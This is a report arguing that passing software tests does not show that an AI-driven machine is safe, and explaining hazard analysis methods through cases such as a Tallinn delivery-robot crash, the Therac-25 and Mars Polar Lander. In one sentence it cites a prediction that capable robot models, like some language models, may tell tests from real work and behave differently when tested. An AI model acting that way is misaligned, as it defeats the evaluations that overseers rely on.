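# Why approving the software does not show that an AI-driven machine is safe, and what hazard analysis adds

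## What software approval covers, and what safety means for a machine

AI systems now drive taxis, carry parcels along pavements and move goods around warehouses. Before a company puts a new version of such software on its machines, somebody has to approve it, usually on the basis of digital evidence such as test results, scores on recorded data, simulated journeys, a colleague's review of the code and a completed checklist. *Software approval* here means a release decision based on such evidence. Companies release websites and phone apps the same way, mostly with acceptable results.

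A machine that moves can also hurt people, and whether it does depends on things a software test leaves out, such as the machine's weight and speed, how well its brakes grip, and who is standing nearby. Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and weapons use *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for the states in which a machine could hurt someone, the causes of those states, and the constraints that would prevent them. Even when a team does both well, the software can pass its tests while the hazard analysis shows that the machine is unsafe.

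Delivery robots illustrate the difference. Starship Technologies runs about 2,700 of them, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. Each can carry up to 15 kilograms over five kilometres and uses several cameras to find its way along the pavement, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026). On the evening of 26 October 2026, one of these robots drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus driver braked sharply, the bus struck the robot, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. The injuries were probably minor. When the driver asked, nobody aboard wanted an ambulance, though a passenger later complained to the company about their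 health, according to ERR's follow-up, *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*.

### What a release decision rests on

Practice varies by company, but most release decisions use some mix of the following evidence. The robot examples are illustrations and do not describe Starship's own process.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Example on a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
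| Unit tests | Does one small piece of code give the right output for a given input? | The code that converts wheel turns into distance gives two metres when the robot has moved two metres |
| Integration tests | Do the pieces work together? | A stop command from the planning code reaches the motor controller in time |
| Scores on held-out data | How often is a trained model right on examples kept out of its training? | The share of recorded traffic lights whose colour the model gets right |
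| Simulation | How does the software behave in a virtual street? | Thousands of virtual crossings with virtual cars |
| Code review | Can a second engineer find a mistake? | A colleague notices that a timer never resets |
| Security review | Could an outsider take control or tamper with the inputs? | A specialist tries to send the robot false commands |
| Release board | Did the team finish the required checks, and who accepts the problems still open? | Managers sign off the version for the fleet |

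When software includes a *learned component*, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from explicitly written rules, approval depends mostly on scores on data held out from training. Starship trains its models on a record of roughly 200 million road crossings, according to estonia.ee. No line of code in such a model defines what a red light looks like at dusk, so a code reviewer has no rule to check. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes how engineers instead rely on showing that the model responds as expected to a chosen test set. The IET wants the test data to be independent of the training data, and suggests separate teams for development and testing. Otherwise a model can score well on examples it was trained on and then perform badly on the street.

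Even an independent test set covers only some of the inputs that can reach the software. The IET guidance distinguishes inputs to be expected in a machine's intended use, inputs that arrive when some other part has failed, and inputs that an attacker might supply. The Tallinn crash seems to have involved both ordinary use and a failed part. Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's chief operating officer, blamed darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights, and pedestrian and vehicle signals that lined up from where the robot stood, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. He added that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly. Darkness and billboards are ordinary in a city evening, but a test set that engineers assembled from robots in working order would contain no example of a faulty sensor. It is unclear how much each factor contributed,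 since these are the maker's own early explanations.

A full set of passes shows that this version of the software did what its developers asked of it on the inputs they tried, with most of the street simulated. That evidence is useful, and a robot whose software failed these checks should not be on a pavement. But the IET guidance does not treat testing alone as sufficient for any real-world computer system on which safety depends. Conventional safety standards also require engineers to analyse each stage of the design, though according to the guidance, some of those analytical techniques are of limited value for learned components.

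### The loop around the software

A robot waiting at a kerb repeats the same cycle. Its sensors measure the street. Software uses the measurements to estimate the scene (the light is green, the road is clear, the kerb is half a metre ahead) and selects a command. Motors and brakes turn the command into movement, which changes the scene the sensors measure next.

Software approval covers the part of this loop between the sensor readings and the command. The IET guidance treats safety as a property of the whole chain from the sensor to the actuator, which produces the motion. For a machine in a public place, safety also depends on the street outside that chain, because the machine's motion changes what happens there, and that changes what its sensors read next.

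A delivery robot's safety also depends on its hardware, its load, its surroundings and its operators. Brakes wear and tyres lose their grip. A robot carrying fifteen kilograms of shopping is harder to stop than an empty one. Pavements crack, and building work blocks them. A light sensor that worked on the test bench in spring may no longer work in October, so someone has to check it. Starship's staff can take over a robot when necessary, but Aaviksoo told ERR that they don't watch every robot all the time, because with several thousand robots worldwide this would be neither physically possible nor economically sustainable.

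In Tallinn, the wrong command was to go, and it led to injuries in large part because of conditions outside the robot. It was dark, it was rush hour, and people were standing in the bus. The robot touched none of the people who fell when the bus braked, and the same command would have hurt nobody on an empty road. Andrei Novikov, a board member of the transport company, doubted that the driver could tell at once whether the thing in front of the bus was a robot, an animal or a cyclist, and thought that even harder braking would have had much worse consequences.

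Safety engineers therefore define a "system" broadly. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, includes hardware, software, facilities, personnel, data and services, all working within a stated environment. A release board that reviews only the code covers only the software part of that system.

### Harm, hazard and risk

*Harm* means the injury or death of people. Many standards also count damage to property, but this report includes it only where stated. In March 2026, a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics hit a glass bus shelter in Chicago. The company said nobody was hurt, according to ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란*, so the crash caused only property damage.

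A *hazard* is a state of the whole machine in its surroundings that can lead to harm. This is close to the military standard's definition, a condition that could lead to an accident. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, uses the broader "potential source of harm", which would cover the robot's battery or even its weight. For the delivery robot, one hazard is being in the roadway while traffic has the right of way. Misreading a traffic light is a cause of that hazard, not the hazard itself. A robot that misreads the light but stays on the kerb endangers nobody, and a robot can end up in the path of traffic without misreading anything. In January 2026, a robot of the company Coco stopped on a railway track in Miami and was hit by a train, ZDNet Korea reports.

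*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC break the likelihood down further, into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that a robot enters a crossing on red once in a million crossings, that a vehicle is close enough to matter in one such case out of ten, and that evasive action fails in one of those out of five. The chance of harm per crossing is then

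1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/50,000,000.

Starship's fleet makes about 100,000 crossings a day, so harm would occur about once every 500 days. If the same robots used busier junctions, where a vehicle is close in half of cases, harm would occur once every 100 days, even though the software is unchanged. Software tests mainly provide evidence about the first of the three factors.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. ISO/IEC rank these measures in order of preference. The first is to make the design itself less dangerous, for example by building a light robot with a motor too weak to exceed walking pace. The second is to add guards and protective devices, such as a sensor that triggers an emergency stop. The last is to inform the user, for example with a warning label. Design changes rank first because they still protect people when a device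 fails, someone bypasses a guard, or a user does not follow instructions.

Because some residual risk always remains, the word "safe" can mislead. The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. The guide recommends avoiding "safe" as a label wherever people could take it as a guarantee. The website of Avride, another maker of delivery robots, claimed that its robot stops immediately for unexpected objects and that collisions with people or obstacles never happen. That "never" amounts to a claim of zero residual risk, which no maker of moving machines can support. *“배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고* (이, 2026) reports that a cyclist in Jersey City alleges that one of these robots, which have a top speed of 8 kilometres an hour, cut in front of his bicycle in October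 2025 and left him with concussion and a broken collarbone. Avride acknowledged that an accident had taken place and said that it programs its vehicles to comply strictly with traffic and safety rules.

### Checking against the requirements, and against the street

*Verification* is checking that a product meets its written requirements. *Validation* is checking that it does what people need from it in real use. The IET guidance phrases these as "have we built it right?" and "have we built the right thing?" Most of what a release board reads is verification. For example, engineers can verify the requirement that the robot must not enter a crossing on red by replaying recorded crossings and counting errors. To validate it, they have to ask whether obeying the rule keeps people from being hurt at real junctions. The rule is incomplete. The guidance discusses a similar rule for vehicles, which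 fails when the signal is out of order or a police officer waves the traffic on.

Validation needs a statement of where the machine will work. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which the makers designed it, such as road types, weather, lighting and speeds. For a delivery robot it might be pavements and marked crossings in a mapped district, at walking pace, by day and by night, without ice. Starship evidently considered the Tallinn junction suitable, because Aaviksoo said that its robots had already passed it successfully more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung. That total gives limited reassurance, because it does not show how many of those passes took place in the dark, with the billboard lit and a defective light sensor. After the accident the company in effect removed the crossing from the domain when it routed its robots away from the junction during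 its investigation, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents.

### What a rollback can undo

When a new version of a shopping site breaks the payment page, engineers put the old version back and customers try again. Companies therefore release a new version to a small share of users first and withdraw it if errors increase. Because these early failures do little harm, it would often be wasteful to spend months looking for faults that an hour of live traffic would expose.

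The contrast with machines is not absolute. Nobody can undo a leak of medical records, and engineers can roll back a robot's software much as they can a website's. But rolling back the software does not undo a collision. Aaviksoo told ERR that Starship's fixes would be mainly in software. Those fixes may well prevent the next accident of this type, but they do not help the passengers who fell. A gradual release is also different on a public street, because it exposes passers-by to a trial version without their agreement.

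The military standard ranks severity partly by whether harm is permanent. Its top category, "catastrophic", includes death and permanent total disability, and the next, "critical", includes permanent partial disability. An injury that costs someone one or more days of work but leaves no lasting disability is usually "marginal", so the cyclist's alleged concussion and fracture could be classed as marginal despite months of physiotherapy. The Department of Defense also counts a loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic. Equating money with death or disability is debatable, but people using the scale have to consider whether damage could be repaired, which they don't have to do when counting errors. If the damage could not be repaired, the search for faults has to come before the release.

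### Where hazard analysis came from

Hazard analysis developed in industries where accidents were too harmful to be the only way of learning about danger. The US military wrote it into contracts, and the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) calls early identification of hazards, with their elimination or control, the principal contribution of effective system safety. The chemical industry developed its own studies of how a plant could depart from its intended operation. In aerospace, the analysis came to determine how rigorously engineers must check the code, with stricter checks where a failure could have worse consequences. A test compares the output for a given input with what somebody expected. In a hazard analysis, engineers start from a harm, ask which states of the machine and its surroundings could lead to it, and work back to what the machine must never do. For example,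 they might ask whether their robot could make a bus brake so sharply that passengers fall, a question that can go unanswered even when every unit test passes.

A given team might still not have thought of the bus, but the procedure makes it more likely. ISO/IEC have the analyst start with everyone the product could affect, including people who never chose to use it, and then consider both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The Department of Defense standard adds records of past accidents and experience with similar systems. There was such a record in Tallinn, where ERR reports that a delivery robot drove into the wheel of a city bus in April 2020, without hurting anyone. The main methods for organising the search for hazards are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Work on the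 safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) deals with machines that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken.

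## Why correct software can still make a dangerous machine

All of these methods take time, and a team whose software has just passed every check may fairly ask why it should begin another search. The case for doing so is an argument with four premises:

1. Software approval measures whether software conforms to its written requirements, or how well it performs on a sample of cases.
2. Whether a machine hurts anyone depends on the state of the machine and its surroundings.
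3. Requirements and samples leave out some dangerous states, and testing against them cannot reveal what they leave out.
4. A learned component has no complete specification to check it against.

The conclusion is that software approval does not establish that a machine is safe, although the machine may well be.

The first premise needs less defence than the others because it mostly restates how release decisions work. The one exception is that a good code reviewer sometimes spots a danger that isn't in any requirement. To do that, the reviewer has to think about the brakes, the load or the people nearby, which amounts to a small, informal hazard analysis.

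### The same error in two radiation machines

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, had worked on software in dangerous systems for nearly 40 years when she wrote *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM. She illustrates the second premise with a gun, which is as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert but less safe in the mall.

The first Ariane 5 flight, in 1996, is an example. The rocket used guidance software that had worked safely on the Ariane 4. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes how the main and backup computers received the same unexpected input and both shut down, as their designers had intended. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded.

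The Therac-25 is a closer comparison, although it contained no AI. It was a hospital machine of the 1980s that treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that keep the machine from operating in a dangerous configuration. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave more of this job to software in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

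According to Leveson and Turner, the older Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators implicated in the deaths at Tyler, Texas. Nobody had noticed it, because the Therac-20's interlocks kept it from injuring anyone. The Therac-25 used at Tyler, which lacked those interlocks, differed from the Therac-20 in other ways too, and Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so information about AECL's software development is incomplete. The comparison is still informative because we know how an interlock works. It sits between the computer's command and the beam, so removing it can let a bad command cause an injury that the interlock would have prevented.

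In March 1983, before the accidents, AECL's analysts assessed the machine's safety using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a harmful event and branches down into possible causes. They assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. "Computer failure" in the tree apparently meant only faulty hardware and random disturbances. The analysts assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "computer selects wrong mode", but Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. AECL had relied on test results instead of analysing software errors, which turned out to matter most. In February 1986 the company still told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it had looked into an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous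 summer.

AECL's analysis after the 1987 recall did include software, but it assigned the same failure rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, to every kind of software event. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one failure rate to every possible fault in a car. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code, who found no path that would go wrong in the functions that scanned the beam and selected its energy, but the code was so complex that this gave little assurance. AECL therefore added interlocks that work independently of the computer, which seems a better response than calculating a more precise failure rate.

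The Therac-25's software contained race conditions, errors in which the outcome depends on the order in which two tasks happen to run, so the machine is not evidence that correct software can be dangerous. Leveson and Turner consider coding errors unusual in computer-related accidents. They attribute most such accidents to requirements that omit or mishandle some condition of the environment or the system.

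### A sentence missing from a specification

Mars Polar Lander is a better test of that view. It too contained no AI, and nobody was near it, so the loss was of property only. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and nobody heard from it again. The investigating board, in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), traced the loss to descent engines that probably shut down too early. (JPL, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, managed the mission for NASA, and Lockheed Martin built the lander.)

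The lander's three legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, while it still hung from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg gave a signal on contact with the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. It was supposed to use this information only after the radar had detected a height of 40 metres.

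Unfolding a leg could also trigger its sensor. In tests these false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, according to JPL. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more produced two positive readings, so the software stored a touchdown for that leg, and no later step erased it. At 40 metres the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. By then the false signal was long over, and the sensor passed as healthy. With a healthy sensor, a stored touchdown and the right altitude, every condition for stopping the engines was in place. The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Martian gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so after a free fall of 40 metres it would have struck the ground at

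√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second.

Casani (2000), who chaired the board, gave the same figure in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* and compared it with the planned landing speed of 2.4 metres per second.

One sentence in the system requirements was meant to prevent this by barring use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that the project later changed to 40. Engineers left that sentence out when they turned the system requirements into a specification for the programmers, and even the original did not describe the false signals. The programmers therefore had no stated reason to discard an early touchdown signal, and the testers had no stated reason to simulate one. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) confirms that the test plans for the software, the subsystems and the whole system all lacked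 such a test.

The project had several chances to find the fault. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signal. Two weeks later the team held a well-attended review of the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998 engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running. This might have exposed the fault, but somebody had wired the sensors wrongly from a faulty drawing. The engineers fixed the wiring but did not repeat the test. They also simulated a sensor permanently stuck on. The software handled that case properly, which JPL notes gave the engineers some confidence that the software was working.

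No flight data confirm the diagnosis, because the lander could not send any during its descent. The board still had little doubt about it. In each of two tests on a later lander, at temperatures like those on Mars, at least one leg gave a false signal that lasted long enough to stop the engines.

Whether this software was "correct" depends on which document one checks it against. It appears to have met the letter of the specification its programmers received, but it violated the system requirement one level up, and Casani told Congress that the software "was not properly implemented". A routine check that every system requirement had reached the programmers might well have saved the mission. The case therefore supports the third premise, but less clearly than people sometimes suggest.

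Leveson makes a much broader claim. In her Communications of the ACM column, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that in hundreds of accidents she has seen none in which programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This depends partly on how "complete" is defined. If the definition is strict enough, almost any accident reveals an incomplete requirement. The Therac-25 had coding errors, yet it is not a counterexample, because AECL seems to have written down very little about what the software should do. Leveson also gives no tally that others could check. A few clear examples are enough to support the narrower claim that software can cause an accident while doing what its specification requires. One is the Ariane 5, whose computers shut down as designed.

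### Where better requirements would come from

The engineers should have written better requirements. If a team could list every dangerous state and forbid each one, meeting those requirements would make the machine much safer. But engineers can only write a requirement against a danger that somebody has already recognised. Before anyone could write "ignore touchdown signals from the unfolding legs", somebody had to ask what might stop the engines at the wrong height, and somebody who knew the sensors had to answer. Asking and answering such questions is hazard analysis, even if the team calls it something else.

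Tests that engineers derive from the requirements cannot reveal a missing condition, because the tests will omit it too. Other tests sometimes can. An engineer working on the lander for the 2001 mission pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early during a test, let go when he realised his mistake, and was surprised when the engines later shut down. This led to the discovery of the fault, which the programmers corrected with one line of code. Teams should probably test such mistakes on purpose more often, but they first need some idea of which mistakes could be dangerous.

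The lander's story is also a warning to people who favour hazard analysis. After the loss of another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL had more than 50 senior experts draw up a fault tree for the coming landing. They identified a false touchdown signal as a possible failure. Lockheed Martin then described how it had designed and tested the software, and JPL reports that this left the experts with no concerns. They had identified the right hazard, but they accepted evidence about the software as enough to dismiss it. They also did this work late, when the lander was already on its way to Mars. Jackson, Millett and colleagues, who edited a National Academies report on the subject, argue in a reply to Leveson's column that safety requirements should shape a design from the outset. They say that the argument for a machine's safety is more credible and costs less to produce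 if designers build the machine with that argument in mind.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal proof has an advantage over testing because it can cover inputs that nobody would have tried. Engineers write down a property in mathematical form and prove that the program has it for every input in the model. In her Communications of the ACM column, Leveson cites an estimate that TCAS, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, has 10⁴⁰ possible states. A computer that tested a billion states every second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to test them all.

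However, the proof relates a program to a specification, and both are formal objects. If Lockheed Martin's engineers had tried to prove that the lander's software declares a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from a sensor that counts as good, the faulty program might well have passed. They could also have proved that the engines stop only on the ground, if they assumed that a sensor gives a touchdown reading only when its leg is on the ground. That proof would have been valid even though the assumption was false at 1,500 metres.

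A blog post by egdaylight traces this point to the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, made a similar point in 1996, in remarks reprinted in a later Communications of the ACM column. He said that researchers, himself above all, had wrongly expected programmers to embrace formal methods as programs became larger and more critical. The problems that did occur, he said, had nearly always come from poor analysis of requirements or poor management.

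Leveson thinks that formal verification would have prevented none of the accidents she has seen. That seems too strong if it includes the Therac-25, since formal methods are good at finding race conditions. Proof is also valuable for simple limits. Engineers might prove that a robot's software never commands a speed above walking pace, and then check on a test track that the motors follow its commands. But somebody first has to decide that walking pace is slow enough for the place and the people in it. That decision depends on facts about stopping distances and bystanders, which easier proofs would not supply. The later Communications of the ACM column adds that formal notation can make requirements harder for experts from other fields to review. On Mars Polar Lander, a sensor engineer would have been the person most likely to notice the omission.

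### Two detectors with the same score

In the touchdown case, one sentence and one line of code would have been enough. Nobody can write a comparable rule for recognising a person, who may be carrying a box, wearing a dark coat or lying on the floor. Engineers can write useful partial rules, such as "stop if anything comes within a metre". For the rest, they train a model and measure its performance on a sample. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of AI that acts in the physical world, give the example of a robot in a kitchen with a child. They write that defining which of its movements are safe is an open problem and that any definition may be incomplete in ways nobody can list in advance. They have an interest in the problem being hard, but a complete definition is difficult to think of.

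In an invented example, a company is choosing between two person detectors for a machine that moves goods around a warehouse. It tested both on 10,000 images, each with one person in it, and both had a recall of 99%, meaning they found 99 of every 100 people. The person is upright in 9,900 of the images and crouching near the machine in the other 100, perhaps to clear a jam. Detector A misses people at random, while Detector B mainly misses those who are crouching.

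To estimate injuries from misses, suppose the machine decides from a single image. When the detector misses an upright person, that person nearly always sees the machine and steps aside, so one such miss in 1,000 causes an injury. A crouching person often faces away from the machine and cannot move quickly, so one miss in two causes an injury.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Upright people missed, out of 9,900 | 99 | 10 |
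| Crouching people missed, out of 100 | 1 | 90 |
| Recall | 99% | 99% |
| Expected injuries in 10,000 such encounters | 99 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.6 | 10 × 0.001 + 90 × 0.5 ≈ 45 |

Detector B would cause about 75 times as many injuries despite having the same score. The exact ratio depends on made-up numbers, but detectors with equal scores can differ in how many injuries they cause because recall counts every miss equally, while the harm from a miss depends on where the person is and whether they can get away.

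The difference grows when a machine takes many images as it approaches, as it does in practice. If A's misses are independent, the probability that it misses a crouching person in three successive images is 0.01³, or one in a million. B's misses depend on posture, and the person is still crouching in the later images, so its chance of missing all three could stay close to 90%. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, since successive images look much alike.

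Now suppose that nobody thought to photograph crouching people. On the remaining 9,900 images, A still has a recall of 99%, but B's rises to 99.9%. A release board comparing these scores would choose B, which is far more dangerous in this warehouse, and would see no sign of a mistake in the results. But in a building where people never crouch near the machine, B would cause about a tenth as many injuries as A. The board cannot tell from the scores alone which kind of building the machine will work in.

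The company could expose B's weakness by reporting recall separately for each posture. This is a good way to improve the requirements, but someone has to know that posture matters before sorting the images by it. An analyst who begins with the injury and asks who could be close to the machine and unable to get out of its way will soon think of the worker clearing a jam. That analyst may still overlook someone else, such as a person who has fainted.

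### Would a more capable model cope?

A better model might recognise the crouching worker without special training, much as a new employee would. This is a serious objection, and it weakens parts of the argument. If a model copes sensibly with situations its developers never imagined, gaps in the training data, requirements and specification do less harm. Human drivers also work without a complete specification. A capable model could also help engineers draw up requirements and look for hazards.

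A more capable model would not change the first two premises. The release board would still have only a score on a sample, and would still have to show that the machine copes with cases outside it. The machine would still have the same weight, brakes and sensors. A very capable model might detect a faulty sensor and slow the machine down, which the robot in Tallinn apparently did not do. But even that model could not stop the machine in time if the worker was crouching behind a shelf and the machine was already too close when it came round the corner.

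The evidence on how well current models cope is mixed. Alt and colleagues cite robot models that handle kitchens and bedrooms they have never seen before, but also benchmarks on which models trained on large robot datasets fail at unfamiliar tasks. Models that can identify a risk in the abstract have failed to act safely when they meet it in a concrete scene. On one benchmark, making a model reason explicitly about safety made it safer but substantially less capable. Alt and colleagues also expect that capable robot models will learn to distinguish a simulated test from real work, as some language models already can. This is still a prediction for robots, but if they are right, a better model could make a good test score less informative, because it might behave differently in the test than in the warehouse.

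More capable robots will also do more kinds of work. Safety for self-driving cars centres on avoiding collisions, as Alt and colleagues note, but most physical jobs require contact. A general-purpose robot has to lift, push, cut and hand things over, so it cannot follow a rule never to touch anything. Handing a knife to a cook is useful, but handing it to a toddler is dangerous even if the robot recognises the child correctly and moves exactly as its developers intended.

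## Harm from broken parts, and harm when nothing is broken

Handing a knife to a toddler is dangerous even though nothing is broken, but many accidents start when something breaks, such as a brake line or a power supply. Engineers designed most of the older hazard analysis methods with such failures in mind. A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians is a good example for comparing the methods, because it can hurt people whether or not a part has broken.

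*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a research system of this kind, called SMIRK, which runs only in a simulator. A radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a learned component uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or something else. A further check rejects images that look too unlike the training data. If the object is classified as a pedestrian and the image is not rejected, the car brakes at full power. A human does the rest of the driving.

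### Guide words

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) in the 1960s to find out what could go wrong with the flow of materials through a plant. A team takes one function at a time, combines it with each word on a short list, and works out what the combination would mean. For automatic braking, the result might look like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
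|---|---|---|
| No | The car does not brake | It hits the pedestrian at full speed |
| Less | The car brakes too weakly | It hits the pedestrian at a lower speed |
| Late | Braking starts half a second late | At 50 km/h, the car travels another 7 metres before it slows |
| More | The car brakes harder than it needs to | The car behind runs into it |
| Other than | The car brakes for a traffic cone | The car behind runs into it |

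The team then looks for causes of each deviation, checks whether existing safeguards are good enough, and decides what to add. A team worried about pedestrians could easily forget the last two rows. In their workshop, Borg and colleagues identified both "missed pedestrian" and "ghost braking" hazards.

The length of the hazard list depends on how finely the team divides the machine. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies four guide words to the functions of an automated depot vehicle and identifies eight hazards. In the University of York guidance *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins describes a study of a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The analysts applied seven guide words to 24 functions of the system's components, 168 combinations in all, and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. Hawkins notes that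 this study dealt more with malfunctioning components than with the behaviour of the whole car.

HAZOP is good at producing deviations, but the team has to supply the circumstances. The guide word "no" easily leads a team to write "the car does not brake", but it would not lead anyone to ask about a pedestrian in reflective clothing. Hawkins finds little guidance on how to interpret the guide words for automated driving, or on how to include the situations a car may meet. Even so, he lists HAZOP and STPA, which looks for unsafe commands, as the two methods engineers most often use for automated driving.

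### Rating severity, exposure and controllability

A team with a list of hazards has to decide how much effort each one deserves. Carmakers do this with the hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list its three ratings:

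- *Severity* runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that people may not survive.
- *Exposure* runs up to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. It does not describe how often the malfunction occurs.
- *Controllability* runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

Together these ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL. The demands on design and checking get stricter from level A to level D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the three ratings. A sum of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and the maximum of 10 gives D. If the sum is below 7 or any rating is zero, the function has no ASIL, and engineers label it QM, meaning that the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

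Borg and colleagues rated their two hazards in words. They considered a missed pedestrian very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking slightly less severe but almost uncontrollable. The numbers below are one possible translation of those ratings. The exposure ratings are invented, and the last row assumes there is no driver.

| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
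|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a driver fails to brake for a pedestrian | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | A |
| Car with a driver brakes hard for nothing | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |

Failing to brake for a person gets a less strict level than braking for nothing because the driver counts as a safeguard in the first row. Without a driver, the same failure of the same software moves up two levels. Abbaspour and colleagues expect automation to push some systems into higher levels for this reason. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) goes further and calls controllability a potentially problematic concept for a vehicle with nobody on board.

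A malfunction's rating also depends on the vehicle's speed and location, so one malfunction can have several ratings. In the depot study, the analysts distinguish driving below 10 miles per hour, when the vehicle can stop within 10 metres, from driving at 10 to 25 miles per hour, when an impact could be fatal. They also distinguish areas that people can enter freely from areas with restricted access.

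Koopman and Widen point out that companies using these ratings tend to reduce each hazard until it is acceptable by itself, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks. A car with 100 unrelated hazards, each causing an accident once in 10 million hours, would have an accident every 100,000 hours.

### From a broken part to the accident, and back

After finding and rating the hazards, engineers look for their causes, starting from either the parts or the hazards. In a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), they start with the parts. For every part, they list each way it could fail, the effect on the car, and how the car or driver would notice. For example, a radar might stop sending data. The software can easily detect that, switch the function off and warn the driver. A radar might also report that objects are farther away than they are. The calculated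 time to collision is then too long, so the car brakes late, and there may be no warning. This second failure needs a countermeasure, such as checking the radar's distances against the camera's estimates.

FMEA is good at finding a single part whose failure can disable a function without anyone noticing. Because analysts normally consider one failure at a time, they can miss harmful combinations. They can also miss accidents in which no part fails. An analyst could enter "does not recognise a person" as a failure of the learned component and trace its effect correctly, but this would not show which people the component fails to recognise. ISO 26262 suggests FMEA as one technique for analysing hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. Hawkins reports that none of the suggested techniques, including FMEA, has proved particularly effective at that level for automated driving, mainly because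 a car meets so many different situations.

Engineers build a fault tree by working back from the accident, as AECL's analysts did for the Therac-25. They join causes with an OR gate if any one is sufficient, and with an AND gate if all must occur together. The probabilities under an AND gate multiply if the causes are independent, and those under an OR gate approximately add if they are small.

Suppose that a car has two pedestrian detectors and brakes if either of them detects a person. The unwanted event is that the car does not brake when it should. It occurs if both detectors miss the person, or the brakes do not respond, or the power fails. Each detector misses once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the car ought to brake. The brakes fail twice in a million demands and the power once. All these figures are invented. The probability that the car does not brake is then

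(1/1,000 × 1/1,000) + 2/1,000,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 4/1,000,000.

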